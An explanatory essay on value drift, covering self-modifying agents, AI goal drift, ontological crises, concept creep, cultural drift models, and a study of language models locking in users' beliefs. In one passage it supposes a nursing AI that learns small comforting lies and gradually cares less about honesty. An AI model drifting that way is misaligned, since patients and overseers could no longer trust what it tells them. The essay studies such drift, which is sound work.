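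When Gandhi plans to take five pills and stop, he wrongly assumes that his present self will decide about the sixth. The ignorant agent in Everitt and colleagues' model makes the same mistake. A realistic Gandhi would foresee that each pill would lead him to take the next, and would refuse even the first unless he had a way to stop later. Yet refusing also seems a waste, since the first pill alone would hardly change his behaviour and would bring him a million dollars for charity.

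Alexander's solution is a fixed stopping point, which he calls a Schelling fence. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. He would then earn $5 million and keep 95 per cent of his reluctance. At 95 per cent, he would still prefer to move the fence to 90, so the penalty has to outweigh whatever he hopes to earn by going on. An oath works only if the pills that weaken his pacifism don't also weaken his respect for oaths.

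### Small mistakes that grow

Even an agent that sees the slope may choose carelessly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped Everitt and colleagues' assumption of perfect rationality. They considered an agent that may pick an action slightly worse than the best one, by a margin of up to ε. The most it can lose, measured from step t onwards, is roughly:

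loss = ε/γ^(t − 1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, the possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, about 1 by step 23 and the full 10 by step 45. It grows because the agent discounts the future. An edit that ruins everything from step 45 onwards causes a loss of 10 measured at step 45, but only 10 × 0.9^44, or 0.097, measured at the first step, which is within the permitted error. More patient agents deteriorate more slowly. The possible loss takes about 22 steps to grow tenfold when γ is 0.9, and about 229 steps when γ is 0.99.

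False beliefs are less dangerous in this respect. Tětek and colleagues found that an agent that always picks the action it believes is best, but has slightly inaccurate beliefs about the world, may perform badly without getting worse over time, because it never makes an edit it believes is harmful and its beliefs are nearly right. Misjudging the effects of an edit therefore needn't lead to progressive decline, but repeatedly settling for an edit that is almost good enough can.

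These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that real agents need not do so badly. In their model, an agent can make any edit at any time, and nobody else can correct it. A mind that could edit itself only in limited ways, or that had friends who would notice and correct its mistakes, might do much better.

### Change through learning

Values can also change without anyone deciding to change them. Everitt and colleagues leave this out because they treat a learning agent as following one fixed policy whose actions depend on a growing history. In their model, the agent's utility function changes only if the agent replaces it.

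Human values are less protected from change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, list four causes of drift in people: changes in biological condition, such as starvation; ageing; social pressure; and new information or arguments. They suggest that people respond in these ways because doing so helped their ancestors. Evolution gave people rough goals that tended to lead to descendants, rather than the explicit goal of leaving them, and the most useful rough goals for a hungry child differ from those for a well-fed parent. If developers could train an AI to aim explicitly at almost exactly what the training rewarded, there would be much less reason for training to favour changeable goals.

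An AI's goals might still drift, because storing them reliably doesn't stop them from changing through learning. Computers can guard against faults in storage and calculation by keeping several copies and going by the majority. If each of three copies of a digit has one chance in a thousand of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about three times in a million. But if a nursing machine's honesty consisted of many learned habits instead of a single line of code, it might find that small lies comfort frightened patients, adjust its habits, and gradually come to care less about honesty. Every digit would have been computed and stored correctly. Three copies that had the same experiences would all agree, so the majority vote would preserve the new value as reliably as the old one.

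Whether a mind would keep its values depends largely on whether its goals are separate from the rest of its thinking. Finnveden and colleagues note that human values seem to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and that an AI's might be too. Goals also refer to concepts, whose meaning may shift as the AI learns. They still consider it plausible that drift would be exceptionally rare, and think an institution could probably contain it by consulting fresh copies of the original system. But those copies would have to learn enough about new situations to judge them, and that learning could change their values.

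### Fixing values on purpose

People may want to stop their own values from changing. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), says that people can now change their beliefs and preferences only clumsily, for example through new friends, different media, meditation or drugs. He expects that future people will probably be able to choose them precisely, most easily if their minds run on computers. A religious zealot might make himself permanently certain of his faith, whatever the evidence. A political extremist might adopt an irrevocable preference for his party to prove his loyalty. Ordinary people might face pressure to make themselves permanently abhor whatever views their community condemns.

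The zealot's edit goes further than the argument for goal preservation requires, because he fixes a belief and so protects the values that rest on it from learning that might have undermined them. Social pressure can give an agent reason to abandon its values, but here it rewards people for making them permanent. MacAskill also describes self-protecting preferences, such as wanting to obey a certain teacher and wanting to keep that preference. Someone who adopted one on a whim might never undo it. He doesn't estimate how many people would make such edits, and those who value an open mind would have reason not to. He worries most about people who edit themselves in this way and then hold power for a very long time.

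Tomasik considers an argument that drifting values will eventually become permanent, just as a golf ball rolling about at random eventually falls into a hole. A mind would keep changing until it secured its goals, and after that only something outside it could change them. But this may never happen, and he doubts that complex minds can easily secure their goals. A brain consists of competing impulses whose strength rises and falls, so it has no single set of goals to secure. The same could be true of an AI made of many interacting parts.

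Tomasik quotes Yudkowsky's warning that an AI making a billion successive edits to itself is bound to go wrong if it doesn't prove its changes correct. If each edit had a one in a billion chance of corrupting the AI's goals, they would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving every edit. If the risk per edit were one in a hundred million, that chance would fall below one in 20,000. These figures assume that failures are independent and that nothing repairs them, so an AI that compared itself with an old copy might do better. Proof would be safer, but Tomasik thinks it would be extremely hard to obtain for learned and often uninterpretable systems, which he considers the most likely route to general AI. A mind would also have to verify a successor more intelligent than itself.

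## What happens to values when the picture of the world changes?

A mind can store its goals perfectly and still lose them if the things they refer to turn out not to exist. Suppose a priest has devoted his life to the welfare of souls and then comes to believe there are no souls. His goal has neither succeeded nor failed, because there are no souls to be better or worse off.

Writers on AI call this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world and state its values. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the term, with the example of an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If its designers replace its classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

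The designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensations, which stay the same whatever it believes. De Blanc rejects this because people want the agent to change the world, and its sensations are only a proxy for that. For example, an agent that cares only about its thermometer reading might heat the thermometer.

### Translating the old values

De Blanc instead tries to translate the old values into the new model. In his paper, a model is a list of possible states of the world with two sets of probabilities. T gives the chance that each action will lead from one state to another, and A gives the chance of each observation in each state. He looks for a map, φ, that matches every new state to one or more old states, with a probability for each. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it matches, weighted by those probabilities.

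To find φ, he also needs a map in the other direction, here called ψ. With a good pair of maps, either model can do the work of the other. The agent can translate a new state into old terms, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should lead the agent to expect similar observations. A computer searches for the maps that minimize the total mismatch:

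mismatch = sum over actions of [D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when an approximation is perfect and grows as the approximation gets worse.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, but then learns that the corridor has five positions. The table shows the best map he found and the values it gives for this agent and for another that wants to stand one step short of the right end.

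| New position | Matching old positions | Value if the goal was old position 4 | Value if the goal was old position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The other agent now half-values the middle of the corridor, though it had never half-valued anything before. The search found different maps from different random starting points, and de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the map with the least mismatch.

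The method does worse with souls. Suppose the priest gave a value of 1 to a person with a soul and 0 to a person without one, and believed that nobody could see the difference and that nothing could turn one into the other. His new model contains only persons. If φ matches a person to "with a soul" with probability p, the mismatch for each action is −ln p − ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p is ½, so he should value every person at ½. But if he used to distinguish people born without a soul from people who had sold theirs, the same formula gives ⅓. If he values an ancient oak at 0.4, he would save a person before the oak in the first case and the oak before a person in the second. His choice would depend on how he used to classify soulless people, even though he may never have thought any existed.

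De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, notes that it would take far too much computation for large models, and says he wants to start work on the problem rather than solve it.

### Do people have ontological crises?

Wei Dai extended the idea to people in *Ontological crisis in humans*. He imagines a robot that collects loose change around the house until a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics. Its goals refer to coins, but it can't find any in the new model, so it crashes. People have learned the same physics without crashing. Dai thinks this is because they still think in terms of themselves, other people and mere matter, and use physics only for special purposes, so they don't have to decide which patterns of particles count as pain or as themselves. He doubts that this would still work if people could make many copies of themselves or merge their minds.

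LessWrong's reference entry *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai disagrees, on the grounds that a world of people and matter is just the old world with the number of gods set to zero. A reader commenting under his essay points out that finding out something is not fundamental is much less of a problem than finding out it is not real. Coins still exist after the robot learns physics, so it only needs to find out which particles make them up. The priest cannot do the same for God, so the crisis may be severe for someone whose whole life was organized around God, even though little else in his picture of the world has changed.

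Dai also thinks some crises may have no good solution. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept only a principled translation of their values. Such a translation may not exist, because evolution put human concepts together haphazardly.

### Carrying a value over

Yudkowsky is more hopeful. In *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the explainer site Arbital, he imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is only the disordered motion of particles. He thinks they should conclude that heat was always this motion and go on valuing it, rather than despair that the universe contains no real heat. More generally, he thinks that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X.

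He offers this as advice and admits that no one is logically required to take it. Someone who stops caring about warmth is as consistent as someone who starts caring about particles. He appeals to people who are still undecided by arguing that it would be odd to value nothing unless the universe matches human concepts at its lowest level.

The priest can't say that souls consist of something else. For such cases, Arbital suggests going back to the feelings that came before the mistaken theory. If people had come to value caloric, the fluid once thought to explain heat, they should now ask what they liked about warmth rather than look for the most similar fluid. Likewise, the priest might remember that he cared about people's grief and kindness before anyone taught him about souls.

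But several new concepts may be equally close to the old one. The priest could transfer his concern to conscious beings, to living human bodies, or to people's characters and memories, and his choice would affect how he treats a dog or a patient in a permanent coma. Yudkowsky concedes that such "complex rescues" exist. If people had valued both the heat of a fire and the heat of chili peppers, they would have to decide whether to keep valuing both. Yudkowsky also leaves open how much of a person's moral theory to keep. Going back to raw feelings might discard too much, since Christian beliefs about souls helped to produce the conviction that slavery was wrong.

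This matters for deciding whether the priest's values have drifted. His loss of belief is only a change of factual belief, but the new facts don't determine what he will value next. Two former priests could agree on every fact about brains and bodies, yet one might devote himself to animals and the other to the unborn. Both had to choose once they learned the facts, and the difference between their choices is a difference in values.

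### Copies and gradual replacement

Most people have a special concern for their own future, which assumes that there is always a fact about which future person they will be. The philosopher Derek Parfit challenged this assumption in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a machine that scans a traveller, destroys his body and builds an exact replica on Mars. He also imagined surgeons replacing anywhere from a few of a person's cells to all of them. Parfit argued that once we know how much of the body and mind continues, there is no further fact about whether the same person survives. In his view, what matters is the continuity of memory, intention and character. He reported that after accepting this view he worried less about his own death and cared more about other people.

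De Blanc's method gives a strange answer here. Suppose the traveller used to distinguish between "I am alive" and "a duplicate with my memories is alive", although no one could observe the difference. His new model contains only "someone with these memories is alive". This is the same problem as the priest's, so under the method he should value arriving on Mars at half what he used to think survival was worth. He should also value waking up tomorrow in his own bed at half, because his new model describes both events the same way. If the machine leaves the original alive as well, the method gives no answer, because it assumes an agent with one fixed set of senses and actions.

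Yudkowsky's approach gives too many answers. "The same body" and "the same memories and character" are both close to the old idea of "me", because until now they have gone together, but they lead to opposite choices about the machine. Slow replacement is easier, since a body that exchanges a few cells at a time is still the same body in the ordinary sense, and the memories continue too. Yudkowsky suggests asking what someone would value if they had always known the truth, but the answer could depend on how they were raised. A woman who grew up using the machine every day might step in without hesitation, while a woman whose parents called it an execution chamber might refuse, though both know the same physics.

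Minds that can be copied would face this choice in practice. Kulveit (2025) argues in *Do not tile the lightcone with your confused ontology* that AI systems don't need to adopt the narrow human idea of a self, but may do so because people are shaping them to be like humans.

### When a category grows as its members become rarer

A concept can also change gradually, without any discovery. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested whether people widen a category when they meet fewer examples of it. They showed Harvard students coloured dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For half the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell as the experiment went on. By the end, these students called some dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue. The other students'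 judgements hardly changed.

They found the same pattern when students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening and when they decided whether to approve proposed scientific studies. One ambiguous proposal would have given people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would really cause itching. Students who saw fewer and fewer clearly unethical proposals became more likely to reject ambiguous ones like this.

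| What students looked for | Students | Judgements each | Share of targets, from start to end | Estimated effect divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue dots | 21 | 1,000 | 50% to 6% | 7.1 |
| Threatening faces | 48 | 800 | 50% to 6% | 5.6 |
| Unethical proposals | 84 | 240 | 33% to 4% | 5.0 |

Researchers usually treat a ratio above about 2 as unlikely to be due to chance, so these effects are clear despite the small samples. Four more experiments with dots tested whether the effect persisted under other conditions. It appeared even when students knew that blue dots would become rarer, and when the change was sudden. When blue dots became more common, the category shrank. Telling students to be consistent did not help, and offering $10 to the five most consistent reduced the effect but did not remove it.

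Later work shows that the effect depends on whether people get feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and analysed 51 people. Without feedback, the category widened as before, but it narrowed when the computer told people after each answer whether they were right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "yes" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice they are raising too many false alarms. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, also found that the category narrowed with feedback, but the widening without feedback was weak and not statistically significant.

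Albrecht and Spektor review other limits of the effect in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*. In one set of studies, it appeared when people judged the size of women's bodies but not men's. In a further experiment, Levari reduced or removed it by adding more extreme examples of the rare category, which suggests that people judge each case against the range they have recently seen. Albrecht and Spektor add that nobody yet knows whether the shift lasts once the surroundings change. An hour-long laboratory experiment therefore shows at most how value drift might begin.

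### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam described a much slower widening in a 2016 article on what he called concept creep. He argued that over several decades psychologists had extended their concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice to new kinds of case and to milder ones. For example, researchers first used "bullying" for repeated, deliberate aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. They later applied it to adults at work and to messages sent online, and became less strict about whether the behaviour had to be repeated or intended. Haslam connected these changes with a growing sensitivity to harm, and saw both benefits and drawbacks in them.

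Levari and colleagues cite Haslam's work and suggest that concepts may broaden partly because the problems they describe become less common. If serious aggression becomes rare, milder acts may look worse by comparison, and people may not notice that things have improved. This could explain why a concept comes to include milder cases, but not why "bullying" spread from playgrounds to offices. Haslam's evidence is also about how psychologists define their terms, which may differ from what the public cares about.

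### Has the value changed?

Levari and colleagues say that some concepts should widen and others shouldn't, though they take no position on whether wider concepts are good or bad in general. A shopper who can't find yellow bananas is right to accept speckled ones as ripe, but a police officer who can't find any violent crime shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault.

Whether a wider concept reflects a change of value depends on why people widened it. Suppose doctors discover that years of neglect damage children as badly as beatings do, and the public begins to call neglect "abuse". People still want to protect children from serious damage, and they now apply that value better. If a town's police turn to littering because they have solved all the burglaries, they may have the same priorities as before and more time. In other cases only the word has changed, as when people call a rude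 remark "violence" but would give up no more than before to prevent it. (Judges meet a related problem when they apply the words of an old law to new cases.)

The students in Levari's experiment had learned nothing new about the itching plant, and nobody had asked them to reject a fixed number of proposals. The experiment did not show them their opposite verdicts side by side. If a student had seen hers and called one a slip, her judgement would have wavered but her values would not have changed. Her values would have changed if she now thought deceiving volunteers was wrong even when the harm was slight, and still thought so after seeing many worse proposals. To tell the difference in past societies, historians would need evidence of the reasons people gave and what they were willing to sacrifice, as well as how they used the word.

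## How far can chance and copying move a culture's values?

People take most of their values from other people, and some people attract more imitators than others. Luck in who copies whom can therefore make a value more or less common, even if nobody prefers it to the alternatives. Geneticists worked out how fast this kind of luck changes a population's genes, and the same arithmetic applies to customs and values.

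### Copying at random

The standard model is named after the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. Suppose a village has N adults, and a share p of them hold value A while the rest hold B. N young people then replace them. Each newcomer picks one adult at random, copies that adult's value exactly and keeps it for life. Several newcomers may pick the same adult, and some adults will have no imitators. The next generation then copies the newcomers in the same way.

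- Size of the change. Each newcomer has a probability p of picking an A-holder, so A's expected share stays at p. Its actual share varies around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/N. The square root of this is the typical change in one generation.
- Loss of diversity. Let diversity be the chance that two different people hold different values. Two newcomers pick the same adult with probability 1/N, and then they must agree. Otherwise, they are as likely to differ as two of the adults were. On average, diversity therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/N per generation.
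- Chance of taking over. If nobody invents new values, either A or B eventually takes over completely. Because A's expected share never changes, its chance of winning must equal its starting share. A value that 30 per cent of people hold will win 30 per cent of the time.

| Role models (N) | Typical change in one generation from an even split | Generations until diversity halves | Chance that a value with one holder takes over |
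|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 69 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | about 6,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | about 693,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If a generation lasts 25 years, the village with 100 role models loses half its diversity in about 1,700 years, and a town with 10,000 takes more than 170,000. Over a century, chance would typically change the share of people holding an evenly split value by about 10 percentage points in the village and 1 in the town. Chance might explain why two remote valleys came to disagree about whether cousins may marry, but it cannot explain a large shift in a modern nation's opinions within a few decades, unless people there copy only a small number of role models.

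### Famous models, conformity and new ideas

N is the number of role models, which may be small even in a large country. Suppose half the young people in a nation of a million copy one famous singer, while the rest copy ordinary people at random. If the population starts evenly split, the share holding A rises to about 75 per cent if the singer holds it and falls to about 25 per cent if she doesn't. A change of about 25 percentage points is typical in a village with only four role models.

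Robin Hanson argues in *Abstraction Worsens Drift* that people have to infer abstract values from what others do, and often get them slightly wrong. These errors may cancel out when people learn from many different examples, but much of a modern culture spreads through the same few films, songs and historical events.

Conformity can make a lead gained by chance permanent. Suppose a culture has two values, A and B, and each newcomer asks three adults and adopts the majority's value. A's share then changes from p to 3p² − 2p³ each generation. If chance raises A's share from 50 to 55 per cent, conformity alone raises it to 57 per cent in the next generation, 66 per cent after three and 98 per cent after seven. The same rule protects an established value, because a new value with 1 per cent support falls to 0.03 per cent in one generation.

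Invention counteracts the loss of diversity. If each newcomer to a population of N people has a small chance μ of inventing a value instead of copying one, the chance that two people hold the same value settles at about 1/(1 + 2Nμ). With 250 people and a μ of 0.008, that chance is about one in five. Most inventions soon disappear, but a few become very common by luck alone.

### Names, pots and patents

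Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, looked for signs of random copying in real customs. They first simulated populations of 125 to 1,000 people for 1,000 generations and counted how often each variant appeared. The counts nearly followed a power law, in which the proportion of variants with v copies is C/v^α, where C and α are constants. Many variants were therefore rare, and a few were extremely popular.

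They found the same pattern in American first names, in patent citations and in the decoration of pots from a valley near Bonn, where farmers used 35 distinctive motifs over about 400 years from 5300 BC. A 1990 census sample contained 4,275 women's names and 1,219 men's names. They used the ratio of these numbers to predict that α would be 0.13 higher for girls than for boys in a separate record of baby names. The actual difference was 0.14.

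In *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change* (2003), Hahn and Bentley followed 99 boys' names that entered the American top 1,000 in the 1910s. The names' average frequency stayed about the same over the century, while the gap between successful and unsuccessful names grew, as expected under random copying. In *Regular rates of popular culture change reflect random copying* (2007), Bentley, Lipo and colleagues proposed the turnover of fashions as another test of random copying.

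But biased copying can produce the same pattern. Hahn and Bentley acknowledge that many mechanisms produce power laws. If as many parents seek out fashionable names as avoid them, their biases may cancel out in the totals. One name may also rise because of a film star and another because of a saint, and these separate causes look like chance when thousands of names are pooled.

The speed of change is harder to explain by luck. Ashley was the most popular girls' name of the 1990s but wasn't in the top 1,000 before the 1950s. Suppose that one girl in 10,000 had the name in 1950, and that parents each year copied the name of a random girl among the roughly 1.8 million born the year before. Over 40 years, luck would typically change the name's frequency by only about half its starting level. Parents must have copied names from a much smaller group of girls or shared a taste for the name.

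These studies also concern customs in which one choice works about as well as another. Few people choose between honesty and fraud as they choose between Clarence and Tyler. The results make chance drift plausible for things people don't much care about, and say little about their deepest values. (Words and grammar provide a longer record for similar tests.)

### Copies that lean the same way

Copying errors can also have a direction. Anthropologists call it cultural attraction when people who learn a story or rule tend to alter it towards something people find natural or easy to remember. For example, as people retell stories about a god who punishes obscure mistakes in ritual, the god might gradually come to punish theft instead.

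Unlike chance, attraction doesn't weaken as a population grows. If each generation's version of a belief moves a tenth of the remaining distance toward the natural one, half the original distance disappears in about seven generations, whether a hundred people hold the belief or a hundred million. Different societies should also move in the same direction.

Singh (2025), in *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold*, argues that people with no culture who settled an empty land would eventually develop most of the traditions that recur around the world, including shamanism, belief in supernatural punishment, heroic tales and institutions of justice. He attributes these traditions mainly to people keeping whatever seems to help them reach common goals, such as healing the sick, calming babies and getting others to cooperate. This process relies more on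 choice than on copying errors. Much of the convergence also seems to be in instrumental values, since people shared the underlying goals from the start.

Some differences between cultures are also hard to explain by chance. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, report evidence from folklore, music and attitudes that societies differ more when their ancestors lived in more different environments. If only chance were at work, the environment itself should make no difference. However, their theory includes differences in survival as well as learning, so it does not isolate change without competition.

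### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson thinks that whole societies are now drifting because competition between cultures has almost stopped. In terms of Price's equation applied to cultures, the covariance term has shrunk and left mostly the transmission term. He is concerned with norms that people can't easily change alone. A firm can try a new accounting method by itself, but a couple who want to marry at 18 and have six children may need neighbours who approve. His argument in *Our Big Oops* runs roughly as follows:

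1. There are fewer independent cultures. Three hundred years ago, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. Nations absorbed them, and a single elite culture now dominates the world.
2. Cultures face weaker pressure. War, famine and disease used to destroy those with harmful norms. The main remaining pressure is differences in fertility, which take centuries to have much effect.
3. Circumstances change faster. The world economy now doubles in less than 20 years.
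4. People admire activists who change norms, mostly for reasons unrelated to whether the new norms help a society last.
5. So norms wander away from what once worked, or revert to older human inclinations that farming societies had suppressed.

Hanson uses "reversion" to mean a return to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, work, religion and childbearing.

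Merging independent cultures speeds up drift in their overall average only if people then copy fewer role models in total. Suppose 1,000 isolated villages have 100 role models each, with every village evenly split between A and B. In one generation each village typically moves by 5 percentage points, but the average across all of them moves by only about 0.16 points. A single merged society with 100,000 role models also moves by about 0.16 points. But merging also removes the variety that selection between cultures needs. Some of Hanson's readers reply that the internet is creating new subcultures. He answers that the long trend towards a single world culture is still unmistakable.

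The second premise depends on what counts as selection. Slavery lost favour even though most slaveholders left descendants, so harmful norms can disappear when people abandon them. Hanson accepts that people still copy those with high status, but thinks the markers of status have drifted, so copying successful people no longer reliably spreads norms that help a society survive.

The third premise has independent support from the economist Nathan Nunn, who argues that relying on tradition can be an effective strategy, but that traditions evolve slowly and may no longer be beneficial when the world changes. This shows how a culture can become badly adapted without its values changing, but it doesn't show that values are drifting.

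In *Our Slapdash Cultural Change*, Hanson says that perhaps a handful of writers, academics and artists shape each major change in norms, that they typically spend a few hundred hours thinking about their proposal, and that they succeed because they are persuasive. If so, N may be very small for some norms. A reader commented on the post that audiences accept only what makes sense to them. If a thousand other writers would have made the same case, it hardly matters which one became famous. To show that a few people steer a culture, Hanson would need cases where different leaders would have taken it in a different direction.

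Another difficulty for the conclusion is that the changes look directional. Random changes should move societies in different directions, but birth rates have fallen in many of them. Hanson's theory allows for this, because it includes predictable reversion as well as random walks. He also uses "drift" for any change that selection doesn't keep in check, including change in a steady direction. But this makes the theory harder to test, since both steady trends and random changes would fit it. Growing wealth and contraception could also have lowered birth rates without changing what people ultimately value.

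Falling fertility is Hanson's best example, as he says himself. He considers it merely believable that drift also contributes to mental illness, drug addiction, excessive regulation and overspending on education and medicine. Each of these claims would need its own evidence, and one clear example doesn't establish a general decline.

People might also notice harmful norms and correct them, as they have corrected harmful medical practices. Hanson replies that a change in norms has usually spread widely and become entrenched by the time anyone can see its consequences, and that no institution has the job of learning from the mistake. These are good reasons to expect correction to be slow, but they don't rule it out. Low fertility, for instance, is already a subject of public debate.

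Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), would then take over within a few centuries. At their present rate of doubling every 20 years, a group of 300,000 would exceed nine billion in 300 years. Hanson says he called this a "straightforward projection" to signal that it was naive, though he still thinks it more likely than any other specific scenario. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a largely sympathetic essay based on an interview with him, doubts that innovation would stop. It quotes Robert Boyd, a scholar of cultural evolution, who thinks that scientific institutions have made progress less dependent on population size.

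Even if the forecast is right, someone has to explain why it would be bad. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* objects that one culture replacing another is just what healthy selection looks like, and that Hanson's fears about losing liberal values come from inside the culture he claims to judge from outside. Hanson replied there that people who value things about their culture should want to prevent its replacement, and that the fall of a global culture would cause widespread destruction. In *Our Big Oops* he adds that people who want to achieve anything through their distant descendants need a lineage that survives. This makes survival useful to people with long-term aims, though it does not make every adaptive norm worth having. (Whether adaptiveness could be a standard of moral progress is a separate question.)

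He wants to protect cherished parts of modern culture from selection, but by his own account that culture is in danger because it escaped selection. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* raises this tension but doesn't resolve it. A compromise might be to give up some values, such as a preference for small families, so that the rest survive.

### People and language models learning from each other

AI systems could become role models that almost everyone consults. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to other people and then learn from those people again. They argue that this loop could reduce the diversity of beliefs and values until one view dominates and becomes very hard to change.

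In the mathematical model, everyone estimates the same unknown quantity. Suppose 100 people repeatedly measure the depth of a river, each with random errors. After every measurement, they tell an AI adviser their estimate and how confident they are. The adviser combines their answers with its own evidence and announces the result. People treat this result as independent information, but it is partly based on what they told the adviser, so they count their own evidence twice. Next time they report greater confidence, which the adviser also passes on.

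Let N be the number of people plus the adviser, λ₁ the weight the adviser gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the adviser's. One unit of confidence from each person returns to each of them as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. The group becomes permanently stuck on a false answer if:

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Above this threshold, the echo grows exponentially while each new measurement adds only a fixed amount of evidence, so early errors are never corrected. With 100 people and one adviser, the threshold is crossed when both weights exceed 0.1. In simulations, the group's estimate approached the truth when the product was 0.9, but all 15 runs settled on a false estimate when it was 1.1.

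The threshold looks easy to cross because the adviser adds up everyone's confidence. If it took an average instead, giving each of the 100 people a weight of one hundredth, the product would be λ₂, and people would get stuck only if they trusted the adviser more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues partly recognize this, noting that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Their result concerns facts, but an early accident could become permanent in much the same way when people ask an adviser what is right.

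They next simulated 100 people with a language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and used the same model as the adviser. The simulated people began with opinions from an online debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. After repeatedly consulting the adviser, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion on all four topics. On one topic, the average opinion moved from about 0.5 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that such a loop can produce agreement among language models. Real people may be more stubborn and, unlike the simulated people, they talk to each other and meet new evidence.

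The researchers also analysed a year of real users' conversations on a site that gave people access to ChatGPT, from a collection covering 167,062 users. They measured how widely the concepts in people's messages varied, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could test. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures pointed to less diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

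Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Their measure also depends on which subjects people raise, not which side they take. If more users start writing about abortion, the diversity score can fall even if they disagree about it as much as before.

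## What does language change show about undirected drift?

Large collections of dated text have made it possible to see a language change, Robin Clark, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn Today, the university's news site. The linguist Leonard Bloomfield had held that nobody could ever do this. The English collections run from the twelfth century to the twenty-first, and researchers can count how often writers in each period chose one form over another. No other part of culture has so good a record. Many of the choices also make no practical difference. An American gains or loses nothing by saying "snuck" instead of "sneaked", for example. Language is therefore a good place to check whether luck in who copies whom can change a whole culture.

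Linguists usually attributed such changes to causes like ease of pronunciation or the prestige of certain speakers. *Evolutionary forces in language change* (Ahern, Newberry and colleagues, 2016) argued that researchers should first check whether chance alone could have produced the changes.

### Sapir's drift

Linguists already used "drift" to mean directed change. Sapir (1921), in *Language as a Historical Product*, noted that no two people talk exactly alike, even if they belong to the same generation and place. He thought a language nevertheless moves in a definite direction, which he called its drift. English, for instance, was losing its case endings and moving towards words that never change their form.

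Sapir also noticed that related languages can change in strikingly similar ways after they separate, even without contact. According to *Unity and disunity in evolutionary sciences*, many linguists dismiss this observation as mystical. The article suggests that the similarity arises because the parts of a language depend on one another. Two languages that inherit the same structure may therefore be prone to the same later changes. The tests below all concern chance drift, which has no such direction.

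### The Frequency Increment Test

Population geneticists devised the Frequency Increment Test to detect selection in records of gene frequencies. For words, it starts with the share of speakers or writers who use a new form in successive periods, and rescales each change in that share:

Y = (new share − old share) / √(2 × old share × (1 − old share) × time between them)

The denominator is needed because chance moves a form further when about half the population uses it than when it is rare or nearly universal, and further over a long interval than a short one. If only chance is at work, the rescaled changes should scatter around zero. The test statistic, t, is the average of these changes divided by its standard error, which is large when the changes vary widely.

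Here are two invented verbs whose new forms both rise from 20 to 75 per cent over five equally spaced periods:

| Share using the new form (%) | Rescaled changes | t |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 45, 60, 75 | 0.18, 0.23, 0.21, 0.22 | 18 |
| 20, 50, 35, 80, 75 | 0.53, −0.21, 0.67, −0.09 | 1.0 |

With four changes, chance produces a t above 3.2 or below -3.2 only one time in twenty. The test therefore rejects chance for the steady verb but not the erratic one, though both end up in the same place. The test doesn't require knowing how many role models speakers copy, because a smaller number would enlarge all the changes by the same factor and leave t unchanged.

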